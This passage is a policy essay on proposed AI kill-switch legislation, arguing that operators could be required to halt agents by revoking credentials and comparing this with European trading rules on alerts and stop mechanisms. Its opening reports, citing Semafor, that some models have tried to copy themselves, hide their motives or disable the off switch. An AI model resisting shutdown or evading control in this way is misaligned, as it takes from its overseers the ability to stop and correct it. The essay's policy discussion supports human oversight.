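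Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that advanced models may resist being switched off, and that some have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the off switch. Requiring operators to halt an agent largely avoids this problem, because they can cancel its credentials without the model's cooperation.

The European trading rules already contain much of the wording a legislature would need. They require an alert, a way to stop and somebody with access to it. A legislature could extend those requirements to AI agents and add an express duty to act. Deciding who has to comply would be harder. Trading firms hold licences, employ compliance staff and know that a regulator may inspect them. An AI agent's operator may be a bank, or a plumber who uses one to send invoices, and requiring the plumber to have a five-second alert and a compliance officer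 would be excessive. A duty to act on known harm is much easier to meet than a duty to monitor, so a law could reasonably apply the first to every operator and the second only to those whose agents can do serious damage.
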